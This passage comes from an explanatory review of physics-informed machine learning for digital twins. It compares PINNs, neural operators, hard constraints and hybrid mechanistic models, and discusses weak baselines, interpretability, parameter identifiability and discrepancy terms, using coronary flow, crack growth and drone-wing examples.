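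If the true flows are 100, 70 and 30, the correction makes two of the values slightly worse but brings the three as a whole closer to the truth. When a law this simple is true, projection can never move the values as a whole further from the truth. But if the missing 6 ml left through a small side branch that the scan did not show, the network was right and the projection makes all three values wrong. In *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning*, Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2025) warn that strictly enforcing a law that comes from flawed physics can do more harm than calculating with slightly wrong equations.

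### Surrogates and neural operators

A typical surrogate maps a few inputs to a few outputs, such as an artery's dimensions to its FFR. A neural operator is a surrogate that maps one whole function to another. For example, it could take an artery's shape and the flow entering it over a heartbeat, and return the pressure at every point. The two best-known designs are DeepONet and the Fourier neural operator (FNO). An FNO splits its input into waves of different lengths, multiplies the longer waves by learned factors and converts the result back. It repeats this several times, with simple nonlinear steps in between.

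A standard PINN solves one problem, so it needs retraining for each new patient or load. A neural operator learns from many solved problems and can then handle each new case with one quick pass through the network. It normally learns its physics from the training data, so it offers no more guarantees than any other surrogate. Developers can add an equation penalty to its training objective, but this is also a soft constraint.

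*CodePDE* (2025), a paper about using language models to write equation solvers, lists errors for all these methods on standard test problems. On the three equations with a PINN result, the geometric mean error was 0.0009 for conventional solvers, 0.0044 for the FNO and 0.081 for the PINN. The FNO was more accurate than the conventional solver on one of the three. Much of the PINN's average error comes from one equation, where its error was 0.85.

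### A mechanistic model with one learned part

Another design keeps the equations as working code and gives a network only the piece that is uncertain. At each time step, the program computes the rate of change from the known equations, adds the network's contribution, and moves the state forward:

next state = state + Δt × (known physics + network)

During training, the software compares the predicted curve with measurements and sends the error back through all the time steps to adjust the network. Unlike a PINN, which needs its equation only during training, this model uses the equation in every prediction, and an engineer can still read the equation in the trained model. The same structure can also include a learned correction for equations that are wrong.

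Spotorno and colleagues tested this design, which they call a hybrid recurrent PINN, on NASA data from lithium-ion batteries. The model had to predict the voltage of a discharging battery from the current and the temperature. Everything else, such as the charge inside each electrode, was hidden. They programmed the known electrochemistry and replaced one complicated term, for the non-ideal behaviour of the electrodes, with small networks. They compared the hybrid with a PINN and with a neural ODE, in which a network learns the entire rate of change from data. The figures are averages over 25 runs.

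| Model | Voltage error (V) | Training time | Time per prediction | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent hybrid, large | 0.038 | 23 min | 3.5 s | 10,078 |
| Recurrent hybrid, small | 0.100 | 17 min | 3.4 s | 68 |
| PINN | 0.113 | 4 min | 0.01 s | 10,174 |
| Neural ODE | 0.146 | 19 min | 0.16 s | 10,120 |

The large hybrid had about a third of the PINN's error but took about 350 times as long per prediction, with nearly all of that time spent on the programmed physics. Each prediction took 3.5 seconds, which is fast enough for an engineer planning next month's maintenance. But repeating the prediction 1,000 times to estimate its uncertainty would take almost an hour, compared with ten seconds for the PINN. The small hybrid, with 68 weights, was more accurate than a neural ODE with 10,000.

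The accuracy gap probably overstates the hybrid's advantage. Spotorno and colleagues gave every model raw, unscaled data and the same untuned settings, which they acknowledge puts the PINN and the neural ODE at a disadvantage. They also used only the first two discharges of each battery, so the experiment shows that the hybrid can reproduce the voltage of a healthy battery. That is useful for spotting an unhealthy one, but the experiment did not test predictions of remaining life.

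They tested projection separately, on six simulated systems that each conserve a known quantity or obey a known constraint. A neural ODE with projection kept the average violation near 0.0000002 in five of them and failed numerically in the sixth. The paper's text reports similar precision for the hybrid, but its results table lists average violations between 0.05 and 2.2. For a rotating rigid body, the hybrid's violation was 0.50 with projection and 0.495 without it. Either the hybrid's projection did not work as intended or the software measured the violation differently, so the good evidence for projection comes from the neural ODE. For the same body, a soft penalty nearly quadrupled the prediction error and barely reduced the violation.

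Projection was also slow and sometimes unstable. The version that solves the full nonlinear problem at each step took over 2.7 hours to train on a simple mass on a spring, while a PINN took five seconds. It failed completely on a predator–prey model, with both the hybrid and the neural ODE. Spotorno and colleagues blame stiffness, a mixture of very fast and very slow changes that needs a special solver.

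How much the known physics helped depended on how much of the behaviour it covered. For a robot arm, the hybrid trained on a tenth of the data was far more accurate than a PINN trained on all of it, but the known part already described the arm's whole motion and left the network nothing to learn. For the mass on a spring, the known part consisted only of the fact that velocity is the rate of change of position, and the PINN did better.

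### When training fails although the equations are right

A PINN can have correct equations and a large enough network and still give a wrong answer, because training does not find the right weights. Krishnapriyan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 on problems with known solutions. One was convection, in which a flow carries something along:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

Here u could be the concentration of dye in a stream, x the position and β the speed of the flow. If the dye starts as a sine wave, the solution is the same wave shifted by a distance βt. The researchers trained a network with four layers of 50 units, at least ten times for each setting. It worked for slow flows, but for β above 10 the error was almost 100 per cent, the same as outputting zero everywhere would give. On an equation for a substance that spreads while it reacts, the error reached 93 per cent.

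An output of zero satisfies the convection equation, as it does the cooling equation. A network can therefore match the starting wave, go flat soon afterwards, and break the equation only during the short transition, which adds little to the average equation error. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) describes the typical failure as an equation error close to zero with a solution far from the truth.

The same network succeeded when Krishnapriyan and colleagues changed the training, so it was not too small. They either began with a slow flow and raised β gradually, or trained on short stretches of time, one after another. These changes cut the error by up to 10 to 100 times. Simply reducing λ also made training easier, but the solutions did not satisfy the equation.

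Unbalanced gradients are one cause of such failures. *Enhancing Stability of Physics-Informed Neural Network Training Through Saddle-Point Reformulation* (2025) measured how strongly each part of the loss pulled on the weights. During the first 10,000 steps on one test problem, the pull from the equation averaged about 3,500 times the pull from the boundary conditions, even with an optimizer designed to balance the two. The network ended up approximating only the boundary conditions well, and a solution that matches the known values at the boundary can still be wrong everywhere inside it.

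Recent work has made these failures less common. *FP64 is All You Need* attributes many of them to coarse numerical rounding that makes training stop too early, and recommends 64-bit arithmetic instead of the usual 32-bit. Other researchers have changed the optimizer, the procedure that uses gradients to update the weights. Adam, the standard optimizer, scales the step for each weight separately. SOAP, a newer one, also accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together.

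*Coupling-Robust Accuracy in Multiphysics Physics Informed Neural Networks via Kronecker-Preconditioned Optimization* (2026) reports results for equations that describe ions moving in an electric field. As the problem became harder, the error with the SOAP optimizer alone grew 118-fold, from 0.00003 to 0.003. When the researchers also rebalanced the parts of the loss during training, the error grew only 2.3-fold. With rebalancing and the Adam optimizer, the error on a two-dimensional version never fell below 10 per cent in 50,000 passes, although this was a single run.

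Remedies can also undo one another. Some methods adjust the gradients so that no update improves one part of the loss at the expense of another, as the cooling example did. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) removed these conflicts completely, then found that the optimizer's rescaling could bring them back. The best training method can also change within a single device. *PINND* (2026), which modelled the movement of charge in a semiconductor, got its best results with SOAP when the voltage was applied in one direction and with a two-stage scheme when it was applied in the other.

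A twin that retrains a PINN for every patient runs this risk every time, and a low loss does not show that training succeeded. The most reliable check is to solve the same equations with a conventional solver. But if that solver is fast enough to check every patient, there is little reason to use the PINN, except for inverse problems.

### Weak baselines and claims of speed

Speed is the usual argument for replacing a solver with a network. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked this argument for equations from fluid mechanics. Of the 76 articles they found that claimed to beat a conventional solver, they judged that 60 (79 per cent) had used a weak solver for comparison.

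They looked for two faults in comparisons between networks and conventional solvers. The first is comparing a fast, rough network with a slow, very accurate solver. A conventional solver also becomes much faster on a coarser grid, so a fair comparison needs equal accuracy or equal running time. The second is choosing an inefficient solver when a much better one exists for that equation.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger conventional solvers, which beat the network in seven. DeepONet's reported 24-fold advantage became a tenfold disadvantage. The FNO's advantage shrank from about 1,000-fold to sevenfold when they replaced a solver on a 64 × 64 grid with a more efficient one on a 7 × 7 grid.

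They left PINNs out of this count because researchers already knew that PINNs are orders of magnitude slower than conventional solvers when the equations and conditions are fully known. For inverse problems, they say, PINNs have had some success but do not appear to outperform grid-based methods. They did use PINNs to test for selective reporting. Of the 76 articles with a favourable comparison, 80 per cent reported it in the abstract. In a random sample of 60 PINN articles, where the comparison would have been unfavourable, only 8 per cent reported it there.

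McGreivy and Hakim excluded solid mechanics, which includes cracks, from their audit. They also excluded surrogates that predict an overall quantity instead of a full solution, which probably include those for FFR. The audit therefore does not show whether a surrogate for FFR or crack growth is worthwhile, but a developer can still apply both rules to such a surrogate.

The audit's conclusions have held up. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026), a review, uses the audit's findings as a model case of exaggerated claims and suggests that many authors come from outside fluid mechanics and do not know which solvers are best. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) reports a re-test of one published method, using the original network designs, in which the mean squared error was 2 to 40 times as high as first reported on every non-trivial case.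 As claimed, the method was more accurate than rival networks on some problems, but the claim that it was faster failed once the reviewers counted training time.

That last point comes down to a simple calculation. The number of cases at which a surrogate starts to save computing time is

N = (time to make the training data + time to train) / (solver time per case − surrogate time per case)

In the re-test, the full method never saved computing time overall. Even if only the network's calculation were counted, the method would have needed about 16 million cases to do so. A coronary surrogate trained on 13,000 one-hour simulations would start to save computing time after roughly 13,000 patients. A hospital might still want it sooner, because a surgeon who needs an answer in ten minutes benefits from a fast model even if the total computing time is higher.

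Von Bargen and colleagues found a similar problem in comparisons between PINNs. Researchers often test a new method inside an otherwise outdated PINN, so an improvement may disappear once the rest is updated. Under their proposed standard, researchers must use competitive choices for every part of the training and report running time, hardware, numerical precision and the number of failed runs. The number of failed runs may matter most to someone assessing a twin, since an average over the successful runs doesn't show how often a new patient's model will fail to train.

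### Matching the design to the use

Chen and colleagues define "real-time" as fast enough for the system in question, and note that developers usually judge surrogates by their accuracy on stored data rather than by the decisions they lead to. Both are reasons to start with the slowest model that meets the deadline. If a coronary procedure is days away, the flow solver can run overnight and a surrogate would only add error. Adding up crack growth with the Paris law takes a fraction of a second, so a crack forecast needs a surrogate only if the stress calculation behind it is slow.

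| Design | Data needed | Wait for a new case | Guarantee | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic solver | Scan or crack size, plus loads and material values | Under a second to hours | Solves its equations to a tolerance the developer can check | Planning a coronary procedure days ahead; crack growth under recorded loads |
| Surrogate trained on solver output | Often thousands of simulations | Usually under a second | None | Comparing stent positions during a procedure; screening a fleet |
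| Neural operator | Many simulations with full solutions | Usually under a second | None | Pressure along a whole artery, or stress across a wing panel, for many different loads |
| PINN | A few measurements and complete equations | Minutes or more if it must retrain | None; training only encourages a low equation error | Estimating a hidden quantity, such as small-vessel resistance, when nobody is waiting |
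| Network with a hard constraint | As for the network alone, plus a law known to be true | From almost no extra time to a further calculation at every step | The one law, if the numerical method succeeds | Balanced flow at an artery fork; a crack that cannot shrink |
| Mechanistic model with one learned part | Repeated measurements from the object or its fleet | About as long as the solver | The known equations enter every prediction; the learned part is free | Batteries, engines and cracks with regular inspection records |

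## Checking whether physics makes the model interpretable

Physics can help a person understand a model, but how much it helps depends on where in the model the developer put it. For example, two coronary models may both obey the laws of blood flow while only one lets a cardiologist find out why the FFR came out at 0.78.

### What physics can add

A physical bias can give a model parameters with units and known ranges, such as the resistance of a patient's small vessels, so a competent reader will notice an impossible value. It can give the model measurable internal states, such as the pressure halfway along an artery. It can also let a reader trace a prediction from its cause, as when a narrowing resists the flow, which makes the pressure drop across it and results in a low FFR. Or it may only make the output obey a law, such as the flows balancing where an artery forks. Many different outputs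 obey the same law, so obeying it doesn't explain why the model produced a particular one.

| Design | Parameters with units | Measurable internal states | Traceable chain | Output obeys a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic solver | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within numerical error |
| Surrogate or neural operator | Only as inputs | Usually none | No | Roughly, near its training cases |
| PINN | Only those in its equation | Only the quantities it outputs | No | Roughly, if training succeeds |
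| Network with a hard constraint | Usually none | Usually none | No | Exactly, for that one law |
| Mechanistic model with one learned part | Yes, if the data can determine them | Yes | Up to the learned part | Only the laws that the learned part cannot break |
| Network that sets a mechanistic model's parameters | Yes | Yes | From the parameters onwards | Yes, within numerical error |

*Patient-specific hemodynamic simulation for left ventricular assist device via non-invasive monitoring* uses the design in the last row for patients with heart failure. A neural network takes ultrasound and blood-pressure measurements and estimates named quantities, including a measure of how strongly each ventricle contracts. An ordinary circulation model then computes pressures and flows from these estimates. A doctor cannot see how the network arrived at a contraction strength, but can judge whether it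 is plausible for that patient.

Occasionally the learned weights have a meaning. *An Interpretable Convolutional Neural Network Framework for Fluid Dynamics* (2026) describes a network whose weights are designed to serve as the coefficients in a standard numerical scheme, so anyone can compare the learned values with the textbook ones.

Different users need different information about the model. A surgeon deciding on a stent needs to see where the pressure falls and which inputs came from this patient rather than from population averages. A maintenance engineer needs to know which load or sensor reading changed the inspection date, and which measurement would resolve doubt about that date. An assessor approving the model for many patients or aircraft needs evidence that its parameters represent the physical quantities they are named after. The surgeon and the engineer rely on that evidence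 because neither has time to gather it during a case.

### Inside a PINN

A PINN's output can satisfy an equation even when we can't interpret its weights. In *Is the end of Insight in sight?*, Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025) examined a PINN that had learned how a thin gas flows past cylinders. A conventional grid simulation mostly links neighbouring points, so its matrix has a banded pattern. The PINN's weights instead looked like random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. This is evidence against a simple banded pattern in this network, but we can infer little from it about what the layers compute together.

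Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PhysSAE*, instead examined the activity of the hidden units in 36 PINNs trained on 12 equations. They tested whether a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer could reproduce individual terms of the equation the network was trained on. In one version of Burgers' equation, a simple model of a wave that steepens and spreads, the sum reproduced 99 per cent of the variation in the diffusion term. It reproduced less than 15 per cent in 95 per cent of the comparison networks, which were untrained or trained on other equations. Patil and colleagues also recorded five predictions before training PINNs on three new equations, and all five held.

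PINNs that failed to solve their equation mostly lacked this structure, so the method could in principle diagnose a failed model. But the method needs an independent solution of the equation to compare with the hidden units, and an assessor who has such a solution for a patient can compare it directly with the PINN's output. The equations were also all one-dimensional and much simpler than those for blood flow in a branching artery.

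Finding a physical quantity inside a network does not show that the network uses it correctly. In *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) tested this on one PINN for Burgers' equation. They strengthened the weights of one layer at a time, by random amounts, and recorded which layer had the most effect on each of seven physical quantities. One layer had the most effect on viscosity in 69 of 100 trials, but strengthening it usually changed the output in the opposite direction to what physics predicts. When they repeated the test on a later part of the training period, only two of the seven quantities still had the same most influential layer, although the equation error remained low. Some of these changes may be noise, since for most quantities the most influential layer ranked first in only about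 a third of the original trials, but noise is less likely to explain the viscosity result.

A model's output can be correct without directly giving the number an engineer wants. Theory predicts how steeply stress rises towards a sharp corner, and a crack tip is the extreme case of such a corner. *Discovering Scaling Exponents with Physics-Informed Müntz-Szász Networks* (2026) points out that a PINN represents this steepness only implicitly, so the engineer has to extract it by fitting a curve to the output, which adds further error.

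### Meskhidze's argument

In *Beyond Classification and Prediction*, the philosopher Helen Meskhidze argues that building physics into a network's design can make it more interpretable, but adding physics to the training objective does not. Meskhidze judges interpretability by functional transparency, the philosopher Kathleen Creel's term for knowing the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs. It does not include knowing how the code implements those rules or what happened in a particular run.

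The first of Meskhidze's two cases is a PINN for the solar termination shock, the region where the stream of particles from the Sun suddenly slows down. Its developers trained it on output from an existing simulation, with an added penalty for breaking the flow equation. The PINN could then estimate a parameter in that equation describing how the gas exchanges energy with its surroundings. Meskhidze sees no gain in interpretability, because the developers could not tell how the network balanced the equation against the other parts of the loss. Meskhidze also thinks no gain is needed, because the PINN is a fast stand-in for a simulation that scientists understand and can return to whenever they want an explanation.

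The second case is a network that predicts gravity near an asteroid, where a spacecraft might land. The standard formula breaks down close to an irregular body, so the developers had less established theory to fall back on. Over three versions, they changed the network's architecture, rescaled its output so that training gave enough weight to high altitudes, and built in a simple known model of gravity. Meskhidze argues that making these changes and observing the effect of each gave the developers better grounds for believing that the network used the physical relationship they intended.

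The first half of the argument applies well to a coronary surrogate, because a cardiologist who doubts its FFR can ask for the full flow simulation if the decision can wait a few hours. It applies less well to estimating hidden quantities, the use for which PINNs are most attractive. In the solar case, the true value was known because the simulation's developers had set it. The resistance of a patient's small vessels is not known in this way. *Accelerating cardiovascular digital twin creation using precomputed virtual populations as Bayesian priors* notes that a circulation model's parameters are generally not measurable, while its outputs often are. A better simulation does not help if the doubt is about which resistance to put into it.

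The second half overstates how much network design helps. *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?* (2025) also recommends building physics into the design, partly because this leaves fewer possible models to search. But building in the physical rule that cracks never shrink leaves a network as opaque as before. Design helps a reader when it gives some part of the model a physical meaning, as the Paris law does in a hybrid crack model. The benefit was weaker for the asteroid network, whose developers gained confidence in it that an outside assessor cannot inspect.

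The best reply to Meskhidze comes from Patil and colleagues. If trained PINNs contain the terms of their own equation, and failed ones mostly do not, then a PINN does acquire physical structure by training through its objective. The reply is incomplete because none of the comparison networks had learned the same solution from data alone. Such a network might contain the same terms, in which case the equation in the objective would not explain their presence. Meskhidze's argument depends on that comparison, which would take fairly little compute to run.

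### A drone twin with readable decisions

Another approach uses ordinary physics models and applies machine learning only to choose among them. Kapteyn and Willcox (2020) gave an early demonstration in *From Physics-Based Models to Predictive Digital Twins via Interpretable Machine Learning*, using a drone with a 3.7-metre wingspan. They built a library of 25 structural models of the aircraft, one for each combination of damage in two regions of the right wing. They represented the damage by reducing each region's stiffness by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent.

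The twin had to infer the damage from 20 strain gauges, which measure how much the wing's surface stretches or compresses. Kapteyn and Willcox used each model to compute the strains in a hard pull-up manoeuvre, then added random sensor noise to each result 100 times, which gave 2,500 examples. They trained decision trees on 70 per cent of these and tested them on the rest. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the strain at gauge 1 exceeds a threshold, and each answer leads to another question or to a damage level. They used "optimal" trees, whose questions are chosen all together rather than one at a time, as in most methods. An engineer can follow the path through the tree to see which readings led to the answer.

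For the damage region nearer the fuselage, a decision tree that used two gauges and asked at most three questions in a row had an average error of 0.88 percentage points of stiffness. When each question could combine the two readings, the error fell to 0.4 points. The other region is smaller and nearer the wing tip, so damage there changes the strains less. A tree of the same depth chose the wrong damage level there in 64 per cent of test cases, with an average error of 20.7 points. Answering "40 per cent" every time would have given an average error of about 24 points.

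The two shallow trees are equally easy to read, but the second is almost useless. For the outer region, deeper trees did better on new data up to a depth of four questions, but those of depth five or six began to fit the noise and were less accurate. The deepest trees are also hard to read, because a tree of depth six can contain up to 63 questions, compared with at most seven at depth three, and each question may use a weighted sum of many gauge readings.

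A wider choice of gauge locations improved accuracy without a deeper tree. The installed gauges were in places of high strain, which are not necessarily where strain changes most with damage. When the method could also choose from additional locations, the error of a depth-three tree that combined up to four gauges per question fell from 11.6 to 9.9 points.

Kapteyn and Willcox then simulated a mission in which the drone was meant to switch to gentler turns once the estimated loss of stiffness passed 40 per cent. The twin made the switch, even though it used the poor shallow tree for the outer region. But both regions lost stiffness at the same rate, so the accurate tree could have triggered the switch by itself. The mission did not include damage to the outer region alone.

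All of these results come from simulated readings, although the aircraft was real and had flown with strain gauges. The method also assumes that the library contains every state the aircraft could be in. If the aircraft had a kind of damage outside the library, a tree would still follow a clear path to one of the 25 models. Ritto and Rochinha (2020), in *Digital twin, physics-based model, and machine learning applied to damage detection*, also used a physical model to train a damage classifier, in their case for a simulated vibrating bar.

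### Whether the data determine the parameters

A parameter with a name and a unit is informative only if the data can determine its value. A parameter is structurally non-identifiable if several values would fit even unlimited, perfect measurements equally well. It is practically non-identifiable if perfect data would determine its value but the few noisy measurements available do not.

*Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches* (2026) describes practical non-identifiability as common, because a model may have hundreds of parameters and only a handful of measured pressures, flows and wall movements. In *From biaxial tests to cardiac digital twins*, several combinations of stiffness values reproduce the same pressures and volumes in the heart, and stretching tissue samples in a laboratory rules some of them out. *The impact of experimental designs & system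 sloppiness on the personalisation process* examined a 36-parameter circulation model under 48 sets of measurements and found that which parameters were identifiable depended on what was measured. Covering a person's full physiological range required invasive tests. An assessor should therefore ask whether a parameter is identifiable from the measurements a hospital will take.

Adding a neural network can create the structural kind of failure. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, proved this for a broad class of hybrids. The reason is easy to see in a crack model that adds a network f to the Paris law:

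da/dN = C (ΔK)ᵐ + f(ΔK)

Suppose the real growth is 3(ΔK)ᵐ in some convenient unit. The model fits perfectly with C = 3 and f = 0, but it fits just as well with C = 1 and f = 2(ΔK)ᵐ. The two versions make identical forecasts for every crack, so no amount of crack measurements can distinguish them. An engineer who compares C with the laboratory value for the alloy is therefore checking an arbitrary number. A display of how much of the forecast came from the Paris law would show 100 per cent for the first version and 33 per cent for the second.

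Loman and colleagues conclude that some hybrids of this kind contribute no mechanistic knowledge, since fitting them is equivalent to letting a network learn the whole equation. Whether this happens depends on the network's inputs. In one example, an oscillator has an unknown stiffness, which acts on its position, and an unknown damping, which acts on its speed. A network that takes position as its input can reproduce the effect of the stiffness, so fitting the model cannot determine the stiffness. The network cannot reproduce the effect of the damping, because the oscillator passes through the same position at different speeds.

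Developers can also replace an uncertain term with a network instead of adding the network alongside it. *Developing hybrid mechanistic and data-driven personalized prediction models for platelet dynamics* (2025) applies both approaches to the feedback that controls a patient's platelet count. Replacing the term removes its parameters, so the network cannot imitate their effects, but the doctor can no longer interpret them.

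Hybrid models need not be this ambiguous. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (Loman and Baker, 2025) reports that, in models of chemical reactions, replacing a known formula with a small network sometimes made little difference to how well the data determined the other parameters. Building in simple knowledge, such as that a rate can only rise with concentration, often helped. These findings are encouraging, but they come from simulated data and networks with at most 12 hidden units, so they may not hold for a large clinical model.

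### Tests a model can fail

The easiest test is to simulate data with known parameter values, fit the model to them and check whether the fit recovers those values. *CardioFit* (2025), a tool for fitting models of the electrical activity of heart cells, fitted a five-parameter model 20 times to data from the same model. The fitted curves were hard to tell apart by eye, but only two of the five parameters were consistently close to their true values. A doctor looking only at the curves would have had no reason to doubt the other three. Adding data from more heart rates narrowed the spread of those three.

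Loman and Baker describe a more thorough version called a profile likelihood. The developer fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits the other parameters each time, and plots how well the model fits. A sharp peak means the data determine the parameter, while a flat line means the other parameters can compensate for any value it takes.

For the learned part, they retrain the model from many random starting points, keep 100 to 200 good fits and compare the functions the networks learned. Comparing weights would be pointless, because different weights can produce the same function. If the good fits disagree, the data do not determine the function. The function may still be wrong even if they agree, because the training method might never reach the alternatives.

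Retraining would also miss the cancelling errors in the earlier coronary example, where the network estimated the small-vessel resistance as 6 instead of 4, which offset the error caused by calcium on the scans. Every retraining on that hospital's data would give 6 again. A test on simulated data would also miss the mistake unless the simulation included the effect of calcium. Measurable internal states are useful in practice because a measurement can expose such a mistake.

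A third test is to change one cause and check both the direction and the size of the response. With the correct small-vessel resistance of 4, doubling the resistance of the narrowing from 1 to 2 should lower FFR from 0.80 to 0.67. The model with the inflated value of 6 would predict a drop from 0.86 to 0.75. It would pass a check of direction alone, but the drop is 0.11 instead of 0.13. The developer needs to state the acceptable range before running the test, since almost any response can seem reasonable afterwards.

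### Explanations after the fact

When a model has no readable parts, developers often add an explanation afterwards. Feature attribution scores each input by its contribution to a prediction. Two popular methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's outputs for cases similar to the one being explained. *Explainable, Interpretable & Trustworthy AI for Intelligent Digital Twin* (Kobayashi and Alam, 2024) applies explanation methods to predictions of how long equipment will last.

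*Uncertainty-aware explainable AI as a foundational paradigm for digital twins* (2024) warns that SHAP scores depend on how the software estimates them, and that LIME can give unstable and conflicting explanations. Even a stable score can mislead, because it describes the model and not the patient. In the coronary example, an attribution method could correctly report that the small-vessel estimate raised the FFR to 0.86. A cardiologist might well find that reassuring, even though the estimate is wrong. Attribution also covers only the inputs, as Patkhedkar and colleagues point out, so it cannot show whether the model's intermediate steps follow the physics.

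Finding out whether an explanation helps requires studying the people who use it, and there is little evidence so far. *Uncertainty-aware explainable AI as a foundational paradigm for digital twins* cites two experiments from 2023 on AI systems in general. Banovic and colleagues found that exaggerated claims about an untrustworthy system made it harder for people to judge its reliability objectively. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that showing people the uncertainty in a system's advice reduced their over-reliance on it. For maintenance twins, Kobayashi and Alam wrote in 2024 that researchers still needed user studies to find out how explanations affect operators' trust and actions.

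Such a study should measure users' decisions, not only whether they liked the explanation. Suppose engineers review 100 crack forecasts, of which 20 are wrong. Without explanations, they reject 8 of the wrong forecasts and 10 of the 80 correct ones. With explanations, they reject 5 of the wrong forecasts and 4 of the correct ones. They agree with the twin more often, make fewer unnecessary inspections and would probably call the explanations useful, but they also accept 15 wrong forecasts instead of 12.

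## Handling behaviour the equations leave out

An incomplete equation can fit its data well and still fail when conditions change, because its parameters absorb the effects it leaves out, as C does in the Paris law. Developers can handle this in several ways, most of which give up some interpretability for robustness, or vice versa.

### A machine with friction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, demonstrated the problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The modeller assumes that

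work = θx

where θ is the machine's efficiency, with a true value of 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and the lost share grows with effort:

actual work = 0.65x / (1 + x/20)

At very low effort the model is almost exact. At an effort of 4, friction takes a sixth of the work.

Suppose the modeller measures the work at efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4, with no measurement error, and gets 0.619, 1.182, 1.696 and 2.167. The least-squares estimate of θ is 0.558 (the sum of effort times work, 16.74, divided by the sum of the squared efforts, 30), which is 14 per cent too low. The fitted line passes within 0.07 of every measurement, so the modeller has little reason to doubt the estimate. But at an effort of 6 the model predicts 3.35, and the machine does only 3.00.

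When a model's equations leave out real behaviour, more measurements can make the modeller surer of a wrong parameter value. O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, fitted the same straight-line model to noisy measurements over three ranges of effort. The table gives the estimate of the parameter θ and its standard deviation for each range.

| Number of measurements | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
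|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

With 91 measurements between 0.1 and 4, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.59 and excludes the true value. The estimate also depends on how hard the machine was working, which gives the modeller an easy check. If an engineer fits the Paris law's C separately to gentle and heavy missions and gets different values for the same metal, either the law omits something or one set of load records is wrong.

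Training a PINN does not protect against a wrong or incomplete equation, because it measures the error against whatever equation the developer supplies. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, trained PINNs on the flow in a square box with a sliding lid. In one set of tests they introduced errors of 5 to 100 per cent in the Reynolds number, which determines how much viscosity matters. The resulting flows differed from those of correctly specified networks by 26 to 71 per cent, but the training loss stayed within its usual variation between runs and so did not reveal the error. Incomplete training probably explains part of the difference in the flows, since even the 5 per cent error produced a gap of at least 26 per cent.

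### Adding a discrepancy term

The standard statistical remedy comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. They add a discrepancy term δ to the model:

reality = model(x, θ) + δ(x)

They describe δ with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves. The modeller chooses how large and how smooth the curves are likely to be, usually centres them on zero, and then estimates θ and δ together from the data.

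For the simple machine, adding the discrepancy term δ fixes prediction within the range of the measurements. O'Hagan's prediction at an effort of 1.5 becomes correct and gets more precise with more data. The estimate of θ becomes much less certain, which is better than being confidently wrong, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. Extra measurements at efforts below 4 do not improve the prediction at 6, because they contain no information about δ there. *Multi-Level Bayesian Calibration of a Multi-Component Dynamic System Model* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a model of how blades deform, where the discrepancy term made predictions more accurate but also more uncertain.

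θ stays uncertain for the same reason as C in a Paris law with an added network: for any θ at all, some δ makes the sum exactly right.

| Effort | Actual work | δ if θ = 0.65 | δ if θ = 0.558 | δ if θ = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | −0.031 | 0.061 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 1.182 | −0.118 | 0.066 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 1.696 | −0.254 | 0.022 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 2.167 | −0.433 | −0.065 | 0.567 |

All three versions reproduce the measurements perfectly, so only the modeller's assumptions about δ can favour one of them. The usual assumption, that δ is probably close to zero, favours the wrong one, because the squares of the corrections add up to 0.267 for the true efficiency and only 0.013 for an efficiency of 0.558. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), such an assumption can keep influencing the parameters however much data the modeller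 collects. The modeller also cannot rely on the data to correct the assumption. In simulations for *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026), the fitting procedure could not pin down the settings for the discrepancy's size and smoothness, even when it was given the exact discrepancy.

Knowledge about friction helps. Friction losses are zero at zero effort, very small just above it, and larger as effort rises. O'Hagan therefore required δ to be zero at zero effort, to start out flat, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. If δ starts out flat, the whole slope of the curve at zero effort has to come from θ. This rules out θ = 0.40, which needs a δ with an initial slope of 0.25. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only with realistic assumptions of this kind. To predict work at an effort of 6, the modeller also has to know how δ behaves where nobody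 has measured it.

Adding a free correction to the equations creates the central conflict between interpretability and robustness in a twin. The correction makes predictions more accurate under familiar conditions but leaves the physical parameters without a definite meaning. With the same patient data, a developer may be able to give a cardiologist an accurate fractional flow reserve (FFR) or a trustworthy value for small-vessel resistance, but not both.

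The conflict matters only when someone needs to know a parameter's true value. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) separates physical parameters from tuning parameters, which modellers adjust only to improve the fit. For tuning parameters, a simpler two-step method may be enough. *Process Optimization Under Uncertainty for Improving the Bond Quality of Polymer Filaments* (2026), a study of 3D printing, fits the parameters with no discrepancy term and then models the remaining gap. On the simple machine, this method would always give an efficiency of 0.558, with small corrections. The answer is unique and predicts well within the measured range, but the efficiency is still wrong.

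### Keeping the learned part small

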